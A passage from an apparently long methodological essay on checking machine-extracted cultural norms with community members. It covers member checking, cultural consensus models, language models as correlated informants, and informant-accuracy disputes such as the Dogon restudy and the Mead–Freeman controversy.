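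Unanimous approval may mean that the findings were right, or that participants found it difficult to disagree. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change in an adolescent eating disorder programme*, researchers sent a summary to twelve participants, and all ten who replied agreed with it. Two of the twelve were also principal investigators, and one of those led the clinical team, so a clinician who objected might have been contradicting their boss.

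*Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors* reports an exception. The researchers posted each participant a summary shortly after every interview. One woman felt that they had misinterpreted her, and they took her objection into account in the analysis. They later visited 25 of the 33 participants to discuss their overall interpretations, and the participants recognised themselves very well in them. One case is weak evidence, but a summary of a single recent conversation does give people something specific to correct.

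Researchers may also be reluctant to hear objections. John Lane, who spent nine months observing an elementary school, admits in a paper written with the school's principal, Karmin Bourdo, that he usually hoped participants would decline to read his work. His accounts of individual interviews often exceeded 20 pages, and few people responded. Bourdo was the only participant who asked for the full study, which described teachers who found her intimidating. She read it the same day, but Lane took more than three months to answer her offer to meet. When they met, she pointed out some minor factual mistakes and omissions but agreed with the findings.

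### Objections and replies

Critics of member checking doubt that a member's "yes" is strong evidence that the findings are correct. People may agree because they are polite, busy or uninterested, or because they trust the researcher as they would trust a doctor. Madill and Sullivan (2017), in *Mirrors, Portraits and Member Checking*, link the problem to what psychologists call demand characteristics, where participants change their behaviour to suit what they think the researcher wants. Better design can reduce this. Birt and colleagues sent patients the results by post and told them that the results could still change. A shorter document also helps busy people, although a one-page summary leaves out many of the details they might have corrected.

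Koelsch describes a different problem, raised by the sociologist Michael Bloor. A participant seemed to endorse a researcher's interpretation, but further questions showed that the participant had missed the main argument and was enthusiastic about a very minor point. Bloor also observed that participants have aims of their own, such as gaining sympathy or protecting someone. Robert Emerson and Melvin Pollner similarly argued that members' responses depend on their relationship with the researcher and on what the report might mean for them, so the responses need interpretation too. These are good reasons not to treat a "yes" as proof that an interpretation is correct. A researcher can learn much more by asking exactly what the person agrees with and requesting an example.

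Members' views also change over time. In an earlier study by Koelsch, a participant called Kira read the analysis about a year after her interview and found her own words unfamiliar. She didn't suspect Koelsch of altering them, but recognized that she had changed. Koelsch replies that researchers shouldn't expect people's views to stay the same, and that the change is worth studying. A late objection therefore doesn't show that the original account was wrong at the time.

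The nursing researcher Janice Morse goes further and advises against member checks, because a finding that combines many interviews may not resemble any one participant's experience and researchers have no clear procedure for handling a disagreement. She argues that the researcher's knowledge of theory must take priority over the participant's judgment of the analysis. Birt and colleagues reply that if a study aims to explain people's experiences and change practice, those people should still be able to recognize their experiences in the results. Lane and Bourdo add that Morse considers only the quality of the findings, and that people might also deserve a chance to challenge what a researcher has written about them.

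These replies defend different things. If people have a right to respond, a member check can be worthwhile even when it changes nothing. In *From member checking to collaborative reflection*, Urry, Chur-Hansen and Scholz (2024) returned a summary to clinicians to get ideas about how to communicate and use the results, which they did not intend to modify. But anyone who builds a norm collection and cites a member check as evidence of its accuracy needs to show that the check could have found an error.

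### When the speakers can't answer

The host in *Outsourced* is fictional, so he can't explain what he meant. The scriptwriters might be able to, but they aren't authorities on Indian hosts. The speakers in other sources, such as anonymous forum posts, may be impossible to reach. Researchers therefore have to ask other members of the community, who judge a general claim instead of an account of themselves.

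When the speakers are fictional characters, community members aren't checking their own words, so they can't have forgotten or regretted them. But member checking also loses its main advantage, because nobody has special knowledge of what the speaker intended. A woman in Pune who can explain what she means when she refuses tea can only guess what a character meant by refusing it.

A personal counterexample is also weaker evidence against a norm than against a claim in a biography, because a norm can exist even if some people ignore it. The researcher has to ask whether others ignore it too and what their neighbours think of them. Community members can be wrong about both, and researchers also have to decide who counts as a member.

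Morse's objection about abstraction is weaker for norms than for most research findings. A patient has no particular reason to recognise a theory about 63 patients. But on Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm only if enough of the population knows that it exists and applies to the situation. If most community members, asked in plain words, have never heard of a rule, that is strong evidence that it isn't a norm. The main exception is a rule that people follow without being able to state it, as they follow the grammar of their first language. Asking about particular visits is a better way to find such rules than asking about rules.

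### Confirm, choose or state

*VideoNorms* used the most common method, which is to show annotators the machine's sentence and let them confirm or edit it. This is quick, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, because annotators who disagreed had to write a better answer. The researchers told annotators not to assume the machine's answers were correct and asked them to be as critical as possible, but acknowledge that seeing those answers first may still have biased them. The annotators' many edits show that they were willing to disagree, but not how many errors they let through.

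A second way is to mix the machine's version with false alternatives without saying which one the machine wrote, so that members cannot agree with everything. The alternatives must all be plausible claims about the same community. If the only alternative to the Indian norm is its American opposite, a member can choose correctly by recognising a stereotype. Alternatives that differ in a single respect, such as how many times the host should offer, are a harder test. Members also need to be able to reject every version, because the correct one may not be on the list.

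The third way is to ask members to state the norm before they see any version. Only this way prevents the machine's sentence from influencing the first answer, and it can also reveal norms or conditions that the machine missed. But *VideoNorms* reports that asking for norms from scratch was "highly ineffective" in its pilot.

That result is stronger evidence against asking very open questions than against asking first. "What norms are in this clip?" has dozens of good answers, while a narrower question such as "A guest says no to the first offer of food. What does the host do next?" has only a few, which a researcher can compare easily.

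| Way of asking | Best at catching | Likely to miss | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or edit the machine's sentence | Errors that a member notices at once | Errors that sound plausible, and norms the machine left out | Low |
| Choose among versions without knowing the source | Wrong strictness, scope or conditions, if the alternatives vary them | Anything that all the versions get wrong | Medium, since someone must write good alternatives |
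| State the norm first, then compare | Missing conditions and misunderstood meanings | Rules that members follow but don't think to mention | High |

#### Would members agree with anything?

*JuICE* has some evidence on how people respond to suggestions. In the first stage, native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, flagged errors. In the second, native speakers decided whether to keep each flag. They accepted the models' flags more often than those of other native speakers in every combination of country and language. The last column shows how many of their own flags the native speakers rated as minor in the first stage.

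| Texts | Accepted when a native speaker flagged | Accepted when Gemini flagged | Accepted when GPT-5.1 flagged | Native speakers' flags rated minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 64% | 84% | 86% | 49% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 72% | 88% | 88% | 34% |
| Bangladesh, English | 73% | 88% | 87% | 20% |
| Indonesia, English | 76% | 89% | 90% | 25% |
| South Korea, Korean | 79% | 91% | 92% | 25% |
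| South Korea, English | 82% | 91% | 91% | 17% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 87% | 91% | 93% | 17% |

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever someone suggests, could explain the gap only if the native speakers deferred to the models in particular, because a general habit of agreeing would raise all three acceptance rates. Deference to the models should produce a similar gap everywhere, but the gap shrinks from at least 20 percentage points for the American texts to about five for the Bengali ones. This argument isn't decisive, because people accepted 87% of each other's flags on the Bengali texts, which left less room for a gap.

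Another explanation is that people flagged more thick errors, such as wrong connotations, which are easier to dispute than wrong facts. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the confirmed errors people found, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. The differences between countries also fit this explanation, since the thick share of the confirmed errors people found was highest in the American texts, where acceptance was lowest, and lowest in the Bengali texts, where acceptance was highest.

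But thickness can't explain most of the difference between people and models. If it did, the acceptance rate for Gemini's flags should be closer to the rate for native speakers' flags than to the rate for GPT-5.1's. Averaged over the seven rows, people accepted 76% of other people's flags, 89% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-5.1's. The thick shares cover only confirmed errors, so people's original flags may have been thicker than those shares suggest. Even if every rejected flag had been thick, people would still have accepted only about 60% of other people's thick flags, compared with roughly 76% of Gemini's and 68% of GPT-5.1's.

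The best-supported explanation is that the models flagged errors that were more obvious. Across the seven rows, acceptance of people's flags falls as the share they rated minor rises (correlation −0.86). The gap is also smallest for the Bengali texts, where about 60% of the confirmed errors people found were plain language mistakes. *JuICE* doesn't report how serious the models' flags were, so this remains an inference from seven rows.

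The writing in the explanations may also have affected the judgments. The raw annotations varied in detail and in the language of their explanations, and the researchers had a model rewrite them in consistent English only after the second stage. A model's flag could have seemed more convincing than an equally good flag from a person because its explanation was better written. The researchers could test this by rewriting all the explanations in the same style before anyone judges them.

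Native speakers accepted many flagged errors that they hadn't marked themselves. Gemini flagged an average of 9.5 errors in each Bengali text about Bangladesh, and native speakers accepted 91% of these flags, but they had marked only 2.9 errors per text in the first stage. They may have overlooked real errors that they recognised once these were pointed out. They may also have accepted flags on sentences that had never bothered them. The researchers didn't include deliberately false flags, which would have helped separate these explanations.

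Approval from a polite community member may do little to correct a collection of extracted norms. Suppose that 80 of 100 norms are sound, and that the member approves 95% of the sound ones and 85% of the misreadings. The member approves 76 sound norms and 17 misreadings, so about 82% of the approved norms are sound, barely more than the original 80%. A rejection is more informative. Three of the seven rejected norms (43%) are misreadings, compared with 20% of the original collection.

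### A script for the Indian host

The three ways of asking work well together if the machine's sentence comes last. The following script is for an interview with one person who grew up in India. The interviewer records each answer before moving on and doesn't change it later.

1. "Tell me about the last time you visited someone at home, or someone visited you. Did anyone offer food or drink? What happened after that?"
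2. "Suppose a guest says no to the first offer. What would you do next? What would most people you know do?"
3. "What would people think of a host who didn't offer again? What would they think of one who kept offering?"
4. "When a guest says no, what could the guest mean? How would you tell?"
5. "When would your answers be different?" After the person has answered, the interviewer asks about a close relative, an electrician and a guest who is fasting.
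6. The interviewer shows four cards in random order and asks, "Which of these is closest to what people around you expect, or do none of them fit?"
   - A host should keep offering, even if the guest declines.
   - A host should offer once more after a refusal, then stop.
   - A host should offer again to relatives and close friends but accept a refusal from anyone else.
   - A host should accept the first refusal.
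7. "A computer program wrote this from a television comedy: people in India consider it polite 'to always offer food and drink to guests, even if they decline'. Programs like this often make mistakes. What would you change? If you wouldn't change anything, tell me about a visit that it describes well."
8. "Which people were you thinking of when you answered? Who in India might disagree with you?"

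The first question asks about a real visit because people may describe an ideal when they talk about hosts in general. The second and third separate what the person does from what others do and expect, and the fourth tests whether the guest's "no" is really a refusal. Describing a second offer before the cards appear is better evidence for the norm than agreeing with the sentence at the end. Someone who describes hosts stopping at the first refusal but then approves the sentence may be acquiescing, so the interviewer should ask about the contradiction and keep both answers.

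In some interviews, the researcher could replace the sentence in question 7 with one that earlier members had clearly rejected, and explain this afterwards. The more often people approved the rejected sentence, the weaker their approval of the real one would be as evidence that it is correct.

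## How can informants' answers be combined when nobody holds the answer key?

If several people who grew up in India answer questions about hospitality, some of them will disagree. The researcher could go with the majority, but that gives someone who has hosted hundreds of visitors the same vote as someone who left home at twelve. To give more weight to the better informed, the researcher would have to test how much each person knows, and marking that test would require the very answers the researcher is trying to find.

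The cultural consensus model, presented in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), uses the pattern of agreement among informants to estimate both the group's shared answers and each informant's knowledge, without an answer key. People who know an answer all give the same one, while people who are guessing agree only by luck. Tennis players, for example, will agree with each other about the rules of tennis more often than non-players will. The anthropologist James Boster had already noticed something similar among the Aguaruna of Peru when he led informants through gardens and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he retested them, which suggests that their agreement came from knowledge.

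### From agreement to knowledge

The consensus model makes three assumptions. All informants share one set of correct answers. Each informant answers independently, so two people's answers are related only because both are related to the correct ones. Finally, each informant's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question, which means the questions are equally difficult.

An informant's competence, D, is the chance that they know the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses, with an equal chance of picking each of the L options. The probability of a correct answer is therefore D + (1 − D)/L. With five options, someone with a competence of 0.7 gets 70% of the questions right through knowledge and another 6% through luck.

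Two informants, i and j, can give matching answers in four ways.

| How the answers come to match | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | DiDj |
| i knows it and j guesses it | Di(1 − Dj)/L |
| j knows it and i guesses it | Dj(1 − Di)/L |
| Neither knows it, but they make the same guess | (1 − Di)(1 − Dj)/L |

The last three rows add up to (1 − DiDj)/L, so the probability of a match is:

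M = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L

Rearranging this removes the lucky matches and leaves the corrected agreement:

(L × M − 1) ÷ (L − 1) = DiDj

The researcher can observe M by counting how often the two people give the same answer. One pair isn't enough to separate Di from Dj, but three informants form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Ten informants form 45 pairs. No set of ten competences will fit all 45 equations exactly, so the researcher uses a form of factor analysis to find the set that comes closest.

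### A norm that two out of three people deny

Suppose Asha, Bina and Chetan each mark the same long list of statements about hospitality as true or false. Asha and Bina give the same answer to 86% of them, Asha and Chetan to 77%, and Bina and Chetan to 74%. With two options, the corrected agreement is 2M − 1, where M is the proportion of matching answers. This gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48 for the three pairs.

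Multiplying the two figures that involve Asha and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Bina's is 0.72 ÷ 0.9, or 0.8, and Chetan's is 0.54 ÷ 0.9, or 0.6. Allowing for lucky guesses, they should answer 95%, 90% and 80% of the questions correctly.

One statement on the list is that a host should offer food again after a guest declines. Asha says this is true, and the other two say it is false. If the norm holds, Asha is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.019. If it doesn't hold, the probability of the same three answers is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.036. If the researcher considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand, the probability that the norm holds is now 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.036), or about 0.35.

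Bina and Chetan narrowly outvote Asha. For true/false questions, this calculation is equivalent to a vote in which each person's weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D). Asha's weight is 2.94, Bina's is 2.20 and Chetan's is 1.39, so Asha outweighs either of the others but not both together. She would have outvoted them both if Chetan's competence had been below about 0.36. A result as close as 0.35 is a good reason to interview more people.

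Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave 40 true/false questions on general knowledge, such as whether Budapest is the capital of Hungary, to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' marks. The method also produced the right answer to all but one question.

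It did almost as well with only four of the students, two of whom knew very little. It got 37 of the 40 answers right, including all 28 that it gave with at least 99% confidence. All three mistakes came from questions on which the students split two against two.

### Do the informants share one set of answers?

The method will produce an answer key even when the informants have no shared answers, so researchers first check whether one set of competences can explain the agreement. Factor analysis breaks the table of corrected agreements into separate patterns and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it explains. If everyone draws on the same answers, the first pattern should explain far more than any other, and everyone should have a positive score on it. Romney and colleagues asked for a first eigenvalue "several times" the second, and researchers usually look for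 a ratio of at least about three. For the 41 students, the ratio was just over five.

Weller's fieldwork in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people illustrates what the test can show. She asked people which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. Many writers had treated the hot-cold distinction as a shared belief in Latin America, much like beliefs about contagion.

The 24 people who answered about contagion clearly shared a set of answers. The first pattern explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%. Average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. For hot and cold remedies, the first pattern explained 23% and the second 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. To check whether the town had two cultures, Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 12 people who had positive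 scores, but these people didn't share a set of answers either. An ethnographer who questioned only one confident informant could have recorded a detailed system of hot and cold remedies without learning that the neighbours would describe a different one.

The contagion results also show that the method finds what people believe, even when they are wrong. Seventeen of the 24 people said, incorrectly, that polio isn't contagious, but Weller was studying the town's beliefs. Beliefs matter even more for norms, which depend on what people expect of each other. A consensus that hosts should repeat an offer is therefore fairly direct evidence of what people expect, but weaker evidence of how often hosts do it.

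Another test of fit, besides the eigenvalue ratio, measures how much the consensus model reduces error. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) propose it in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*.

### How many informants are enough?

The number depends on how much the informants know, how confident the researcher wants to be, and what share of the questions must reach that level of confidence. Romney and colleagues calculated minimum numbers for true/false questions, including these:

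| Average competence | To settle 95% of questions with 95% confidence | To settle 95% with 99% confidence | To settle 99% with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | Well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 16 |

At a competence of 0.8, the strictest standard in the table requires 12 people. The table's sample sizes are much smaller than those for ordinary psychological tests, for which one textbook recommended 300 to 1,000 people. Romney and colleagues justify the small samples partly by the strictness of the three assumptions, so a researcher can rely on them only where the assumptions are roughly true.

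In the researchers' own trials, one fill-in-the-blank question was about as informative as five true/false questions. Two people who don't know what a host does after a refusal will often make the same guess on a true/false question, but they are much less likely to invent the same answer when filling in a blank. This is another reason to ask people to state a norm before showing them the machine's version.

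### When agreement misleads

Passing the eigenvalue test doesn't guarantee that a group has only one set of norms. Suppose 14 informants come from one community and six from another. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own community's norms, and the two communities have the same answers to 80% of the true/false questions. Apart from sampling error, the first eigenvalue would be about five times the second, well above the usual threshold. The method would report the larger community's answers even where the two communities differ. It would also estimate a competence of about 0.78 for the larger community and 0.6 for the smaller one, so people who follow different norms would look less knowledgeable.

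Informants who learned their answers from the same source cause a different problem, because the method counts their agreement as evidence of competence. Suppose two people repeat what the same guidebook says, giving them a true competence of 0.6, while a lifelong resident has a competence of 0.9. The guidebook readers always agree, so their corrected agreement is 1. The resident's corrected agreement with each of them is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Solving the equations gives the two readers a competence of 1 and the resident only 0.54, so the method would choose the guidebook's answer whenever the resident disagreed with it.

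People can also share a mistake without copying from each other. The question the method got wrong for the 41 students was whether an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*. Most of the students said he did, but the star was Kirk Douglas. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can completely guard against such errors.

Specialists can be outvoted when other people share a misconception. Suppose three ritual specialists have a competence of 0.95 and everyone else has 0.6. If the others were only guessing about a funeral rule, their votes would mostly cancel out and the specialists would decide the answer. But if the others all shared the same wrong belief, eight of them would be enough to outvote the specialists.

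Assuming constant competence makes this worse. If only two of 40 questions concern funerals, the specialists' weight depends almost entirely on the other 38, where they may know no more than their neighbours. A questionnaire devoted to the specialists' subject works much better. In a Mexican town, for example, another researcher found that healers agreed with each other about illness more than other people did. Romney and colleagues say that moderate differences in difficulty do little harm but advise against relying too heavily on the answer to any single question.

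Some people say "true" whenever they are unsure. Two informants who approved every norm without reading it would match on every item, so the basic method would give both a competence of 1. This is a serious danger when informants check a list of plausible norms written by a machine. Romney and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by covariance, which shows whether two people's answers vary together. Someone who always gives the same answer has a covariance of zero with everyone. The list must also include some false norms, because if every norm is true, knowledgeable people will also approve everything and have a covariance of zero.

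### Allowing several sets of answers

Later versions of the consensus model drop the assumption of a single answer key. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) presents one for ratings on an ordered scale, such as "never", "sometimes" and "always". The model estimates how difficult each question is and how each person uses the scale. It also allows subgroups to have different answers, and estimates each subgroup's members and answers together.

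With the two communities above, such a model should separate the 14 people from the other six and estimate everyone's competence at about 0.8. But each group then needs enough informants to determine its own answers. According to the table above, six people with a competence of 0.8 would be enough for a fairly good key, but two would not.

Researchers can also let the data determine how many groups there are, as *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) does. Its method uses a neural network to predict each group's beliefs about things the group wasn't asked about. This could save a great deal of interviewing in a large collection of norms, but no informant has confirmed these predictions, and group members could still reject them.

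A statistical group also isn't necessarily a community. Guidebook readers would form a group with their own answer key, and so would people who misunderstood the questions in the same way. The researcher has to find out what the members of a group have in common, usually by talking to them again.

### Language models as informants

Adding ten language models to a small group of informants would be quick and easy, but it would conflict with the consensus method's independence assumption. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes, and the method counts agreement on a mistake as a sign of knowledge.

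Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters when language models judge which of two chatbot responses is better. They converted the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Their main panel had ten judges: five open models with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Models from different companies weren't necessarily more independent. On a set of safety questions, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.60, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

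A correlation this high could badly distort a study of norms. Suppose six insiders each have a competence of 0.7 and ten language models each have a competence of 0.5, which means the models answer 75% of true/false questions correctly. If the models' errors were independent, the corrected agreement between any two models would be 0.25. With an error correlation of 0.60, it would be 0.70.

Fitting the consensus model to all 16 would give the language models an estimated competence of about 0.82 and the insiders only 0.51, the reverse of the true order. The usual test would not detect the problem, because the first eigenvalue would still be about five times the second. On a disputed norm, if one answer had three more language models behind it than the other, it would win even if all six insiders disagreed.

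Consensus methods can still be useful for language models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) used a close relative of the consensus model to combine nine small language models' answers to 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice. A simple majority vote got 63.0% right. Weighting the same answers by each model's competence, estimated only from agreement among the models, raised this to 72.3%, close to the 73.0% from weights based on the correct answers. When the method also used how often each model gave each answer across repeated samples, it reached 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model.

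The method's confidence was much less reliable. On average, it gave its chosen answer a 99.1% probability of being correct, but it was right only 76.9% of the time. Rozza and colleagues found that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent, which would produce this kind of overconfidence. The weights can still be useful, because choosing the best answer requires only a roughly correct ranking. But a researcher who accepts every norm with at least 99% confidence needs the probabilities to be accurate.

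Better statistics may help only partly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that established ways of combining votes couldn't make up for the errors that language models share. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a method that models the dependence between judges directly, but when Rozza and colleagues added shared errors to their own model, accuracy fell slightly. Agreement alone often can't show whether two informants share knowledge or a mistake. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. For norms, these examples could be ones that insiders have already settled.

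A simpler precaution is to fit the consensus model to people alone and compare the language models with the result. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, did this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They prompted ten language models, in six different ways, to answer as someone from each of ten countries. They fitted one consensus model to the human respondents and another to the language models, then compared the two sets of answers.

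| Subject | Share of questions with the same consensus answer | Consensus among language models |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80–88% | Tighter than among people |
| Science and technology | 36–48% | Tighter than among people |
| Ethical values and norms | 34–50% | Looser than among people |

The lower figure in each row is the average for five ethnically diverse countries, and the higher figure is the average for five less diverse ones. On science and technology, the language models agreed with each other more than people did, but their answer usually differed from the people's. A researcher who saw only the models' answers could easily have mistaken their agreement for a strong local consensus.

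These percentages aren't fully comparable because the science questions used a ten-point scale and the corruption questions used a four-point scale, where an exact match is easier. The tight consensus may also be partly due to repetition, since each language model answered six times and half the models belonged to the Qwen family.

Pothugunta and Lalor also fitted a single consensus model to people and language models together. On some subjects, some language models had higher average competence than the people. The researchers warn that a higher score means only closer agreement with the majority's answers and shouldn't count as better cultural knowledge.

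## When are informants themselves wrong?

Consensus analysis can recover what informants agree on, but a whole community may agree on a mistaken account of itself. People forget what they did, fill the gaps with what usually happens, leave out what would shame them and misjudge what their neighbours think. Other members often share these errors and so can't correct them.

### What people report and what they did

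*The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed dozens of studies that compared people's reports with records or direct observation. It concluded that about half of what informants report is probably wrong in some way.

Bernard, Killworth and Sailer ran seven experiments on how accurately people report their own communications. In one, members of a group of deaf people who communicated by teletype ranked the others by how often they communicated with them. Twenty-five members then logged their messages for three weeks. The person they contacted most was among their top four only 52% of the time. Across all seven experiments, people recalled or predicted less than half of their communications. Ham radio operators, who usually keep logs, did no better than anyone else. *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V* concluded that what people say about their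 communications "bears no resemblance to their behavior".

That conclusion is too strong for informants in general. The figure of one half is an average over very different tasks, from recalling a hospital stay to ranking acquaintances, and informants answer some questions much more accurately than others. In one study in the review, community leaders in rural Mexico agreed on when their village got electricity, and they were right. They agreed very little on what percentage of local people usually ate eggs, which happens out of public view. Thomas Weisner and colleagues, in *Concordance between Ethnographer and Folk Perspectives*, compared children's reports with the judgments of trained observers. The children agreed with the observers a little less than half the time on who was looking after them, but about 80% of the time on whether they were looking after anyone else.

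Informants' errors are also systematic. David Kronenfeld and colleagues asked people leaving restaurants what the staff had been wearing. People agreed more about the waiters' clothes than about the waitresses', although none of the restaurants had any waiters. They also gave more detail about the music in restaurants that had none than in restaurants that did. Kronenfeld argued that people who had noticed something reported fragments of it, while people who remembered nothing described what such places are normally like.

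In a follow-up, Kronenfeld and a colleague asked people the color of the chalkboard in a room where they had recently heard a talk. It was blue, but every other chalkboard on the campus was green, and most people said green. When the interviewer pressed them, most of those who had said green quickly backed down, while those who had said blue held firm. An ethnographer could press informants like this to find out whether they are describing a particular visit or visits in general. This would work badly where people think it rude to contradict a questioner.

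Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, used the psychology of memory to predict informants' errors. They recorded who attended a series of university colloquia, then asked people to name those present at the last one. People tended to forget those who rarely came and to falsely remember regulars who had been absent. Frequent attenders made the second error more often because they knew the usual pattern best. The reports were therefore a good guide to who generally came, though a poor record of who attended the last colloquium.

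This partly answers Bernard and colleagues, because ethnographers usually want to know the general pattern. Someone who wrongly remembers a second offer of food at last night's dinner could still describe the norm accurately. But the argument only works if people fill gaps in their memory from experience, as the colloquium regulars could because they had seen the room many times. If people fill the gaps with what they think ought to happen, their reports will drift towards an ideal, which the researcher will mistake for the practice.

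### A cosmology that the neighbours didn't recognise

The French anthropologist Marcel Griaule studied the Dogon of Mali from 1931 until his death in 1956. In *Dieu d'eau* (1948), he reported his conversations with a blind elder, Ogotemmêli, who described a creation myth that shaped everything from weaving to the layout of houses. *Le renard pâle* (1965), which his colleague Germaine Dieterlen completed, presented a different, more elaborate myth. It also credited the Dogon with knowing that Sirius has a companion star invisible to the naked eye.

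Van Beek (1991), in *Dogon Restudied*, looked for this cosmology and couldn't find it. He began his fieldwork in 1979 in a village of 1,800 people close to Sanga, where Griaule had worked, and went back eight times over the next ten years. When he presented parts of the two myths to people there, they said they had never heard of them. Some elders asked if the person who told these stories had been present at the creation. Even Griaule's own informants had never heard that Sirius was a double star. They disagreed about which star Griaule had meant by one of the Dogon names in the book, but they all said they had learned about that star from him.

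Van Beek doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. Griaule worked through interpreters and a few paid informants on trips of up to three months, and he asked leading questions such as "Who comes to drink the blood of the sacrifice?" The Dogon are slow to contradict people of high standing, and a white man in a French colony ranked very high. Griaule also expected everything to have a name. When he showed informants insects, they named 24 kinds of dung beetle, including one that lived only in the dung of grey horses. Van Beek had a similar experience when he asked for simple colour terms. His informants named all of the roughly 400 colours on his chart and told him afterwards that it had been fun.

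Griaule's colleague Denise Paulme had already written in 1940 that Ambara, later a main source for *Le renard pâle*, described customs accurately but that other villagers hardly ever confirmed his explanations. A norm collection could have the same weakness if one informant supplies both a practice and its meaning and the researcher checks only the practice.

Several scholars objected to the restudy, some of them in comments published with it. Rogier Bedaux argued that Dogon society had changed a great deal in fifty years, so failing to find a belief in the 1980s doesn't prove that nobody held it in the 1940s. Mary Douglas complained that van Beek hadn't said whom he consulted. She thought it likely that some Dogon had secret knowledge, as small circles do elsewhere in Africa. Griaule's daughter, the linguist Geneviève Calame-Griaule, replied that her own research on Dogon ideas about speech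 had confirmed what Ogotemmêli said. Buggenhagen, in *Picking up the Thread*, reports her reply and Andrew Apter's objection that van Beek treats deep knowledge as fixed, when it changes with the setting and the speaker.

Social change is a weak explanation, because van Beek could still recognise most of what Griaule's team had written about the Dogon before the war. Jacky Bouju and Paul Lane, who had also worked in the region, reported that their findings largely matched van Beek's. Bouju had spent ten years there and disagreed on only two of 19 points. Secrecy is harder to rule out, since someone keeping a secret would also deny knowing it. But van Beek describes the Dogon as inclined to agree with important visitors, so his informants' emphatic denials are stronger evidence than agreement would have been. He also notes that finding the myth would have been a greater coup for him than disproving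 it.

The restudy therefore gives good evidence that the cosmology wasn't common knowledge among the Dogon, and weaker evidence that no elder ever believed it. Most members of a group have to know a social norm, so good evidence that a claimed norm wasn't common knowledge would be enough to reject it.

### A joke recalled after sixty years

In the best-known dispute of this kind, a critic used an informant's later testimony against an ethnographer. Margaret Mead's *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), based on several months in American Samoa in 1925 and 1926, described adolescence there as fairly untroubled and casual premarital sex as common. Derek Freeman, an anthropologist who had also worked in Samoa, attacked this account in *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983), five years after her death. He argued that Samoans prized virginity and guarded it strictly.

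In 1987 Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, an elderly woman who had travelled with Mead in 1926, said in a filmed interview that she and a friend had jokingly told Mead that they spent their nights with boys. Freeman concluded that Mead had believed the joke and built her account of Samoan sexuality on it, and he argued this in a second book, *The Fateful Hoaxing of Margaret Mead* (1999).

Paul Shankman reviewed the evidence for his book *The Trashing of Margaret Mead* (2009) and later studied the unpublished interviews with Fa'apua'a. He found little support for the hoax claim. Fa'apua'a was a ceremonial virgin of about Mead's own age, not one of the adolescent girls in the study, and Mead's field materials show that she learned about those girls from other people. Before the 1987 interview, the interviewer, a Samoan official, told Fa'apua'a that Mead's book contained insulting lies. Her answers in later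 interviews were inconsistent on important points.

Fa'apua'a also had a reason to call the story a joke whether or not it was one. A respected, churchgoing woman who had once been a ceremonial virgin would have shamed herself by confirming it. This doesn't mean she lied, and she may well have teased Mead. But her testimony can't show that Mead believed her, and she may have misremembered a conversation from 61 years earlier. Shankman thinks Mead overstated how free young Samoans were and Freeman overstated how restricted they were.

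Freeman and van Beek both based their criticism on what Samoans or Dogon told them decades later, but van Beek's case is much stronger. He asked many people and compared their answers with years of observation, and other fieldworkers had similar results. Freeman's claim of a hoax depended mainly on one witness, who was asked about a matter of honour.

### When everyone misjudges everyone else

Informants who are honest and remember well can also be wrong about their neighbours' opinions. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most of the others hold another. This can sustain itself because people who disagree with the apparent consensus keep quiet and go along with it, which others take as agreement.

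Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured this among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Saudi husbands typically had the final say over whether their wives took a job. The men came to sessions of about 30, many from the same neighbourhoods, and each answered privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes, and the closest guess won a reward.

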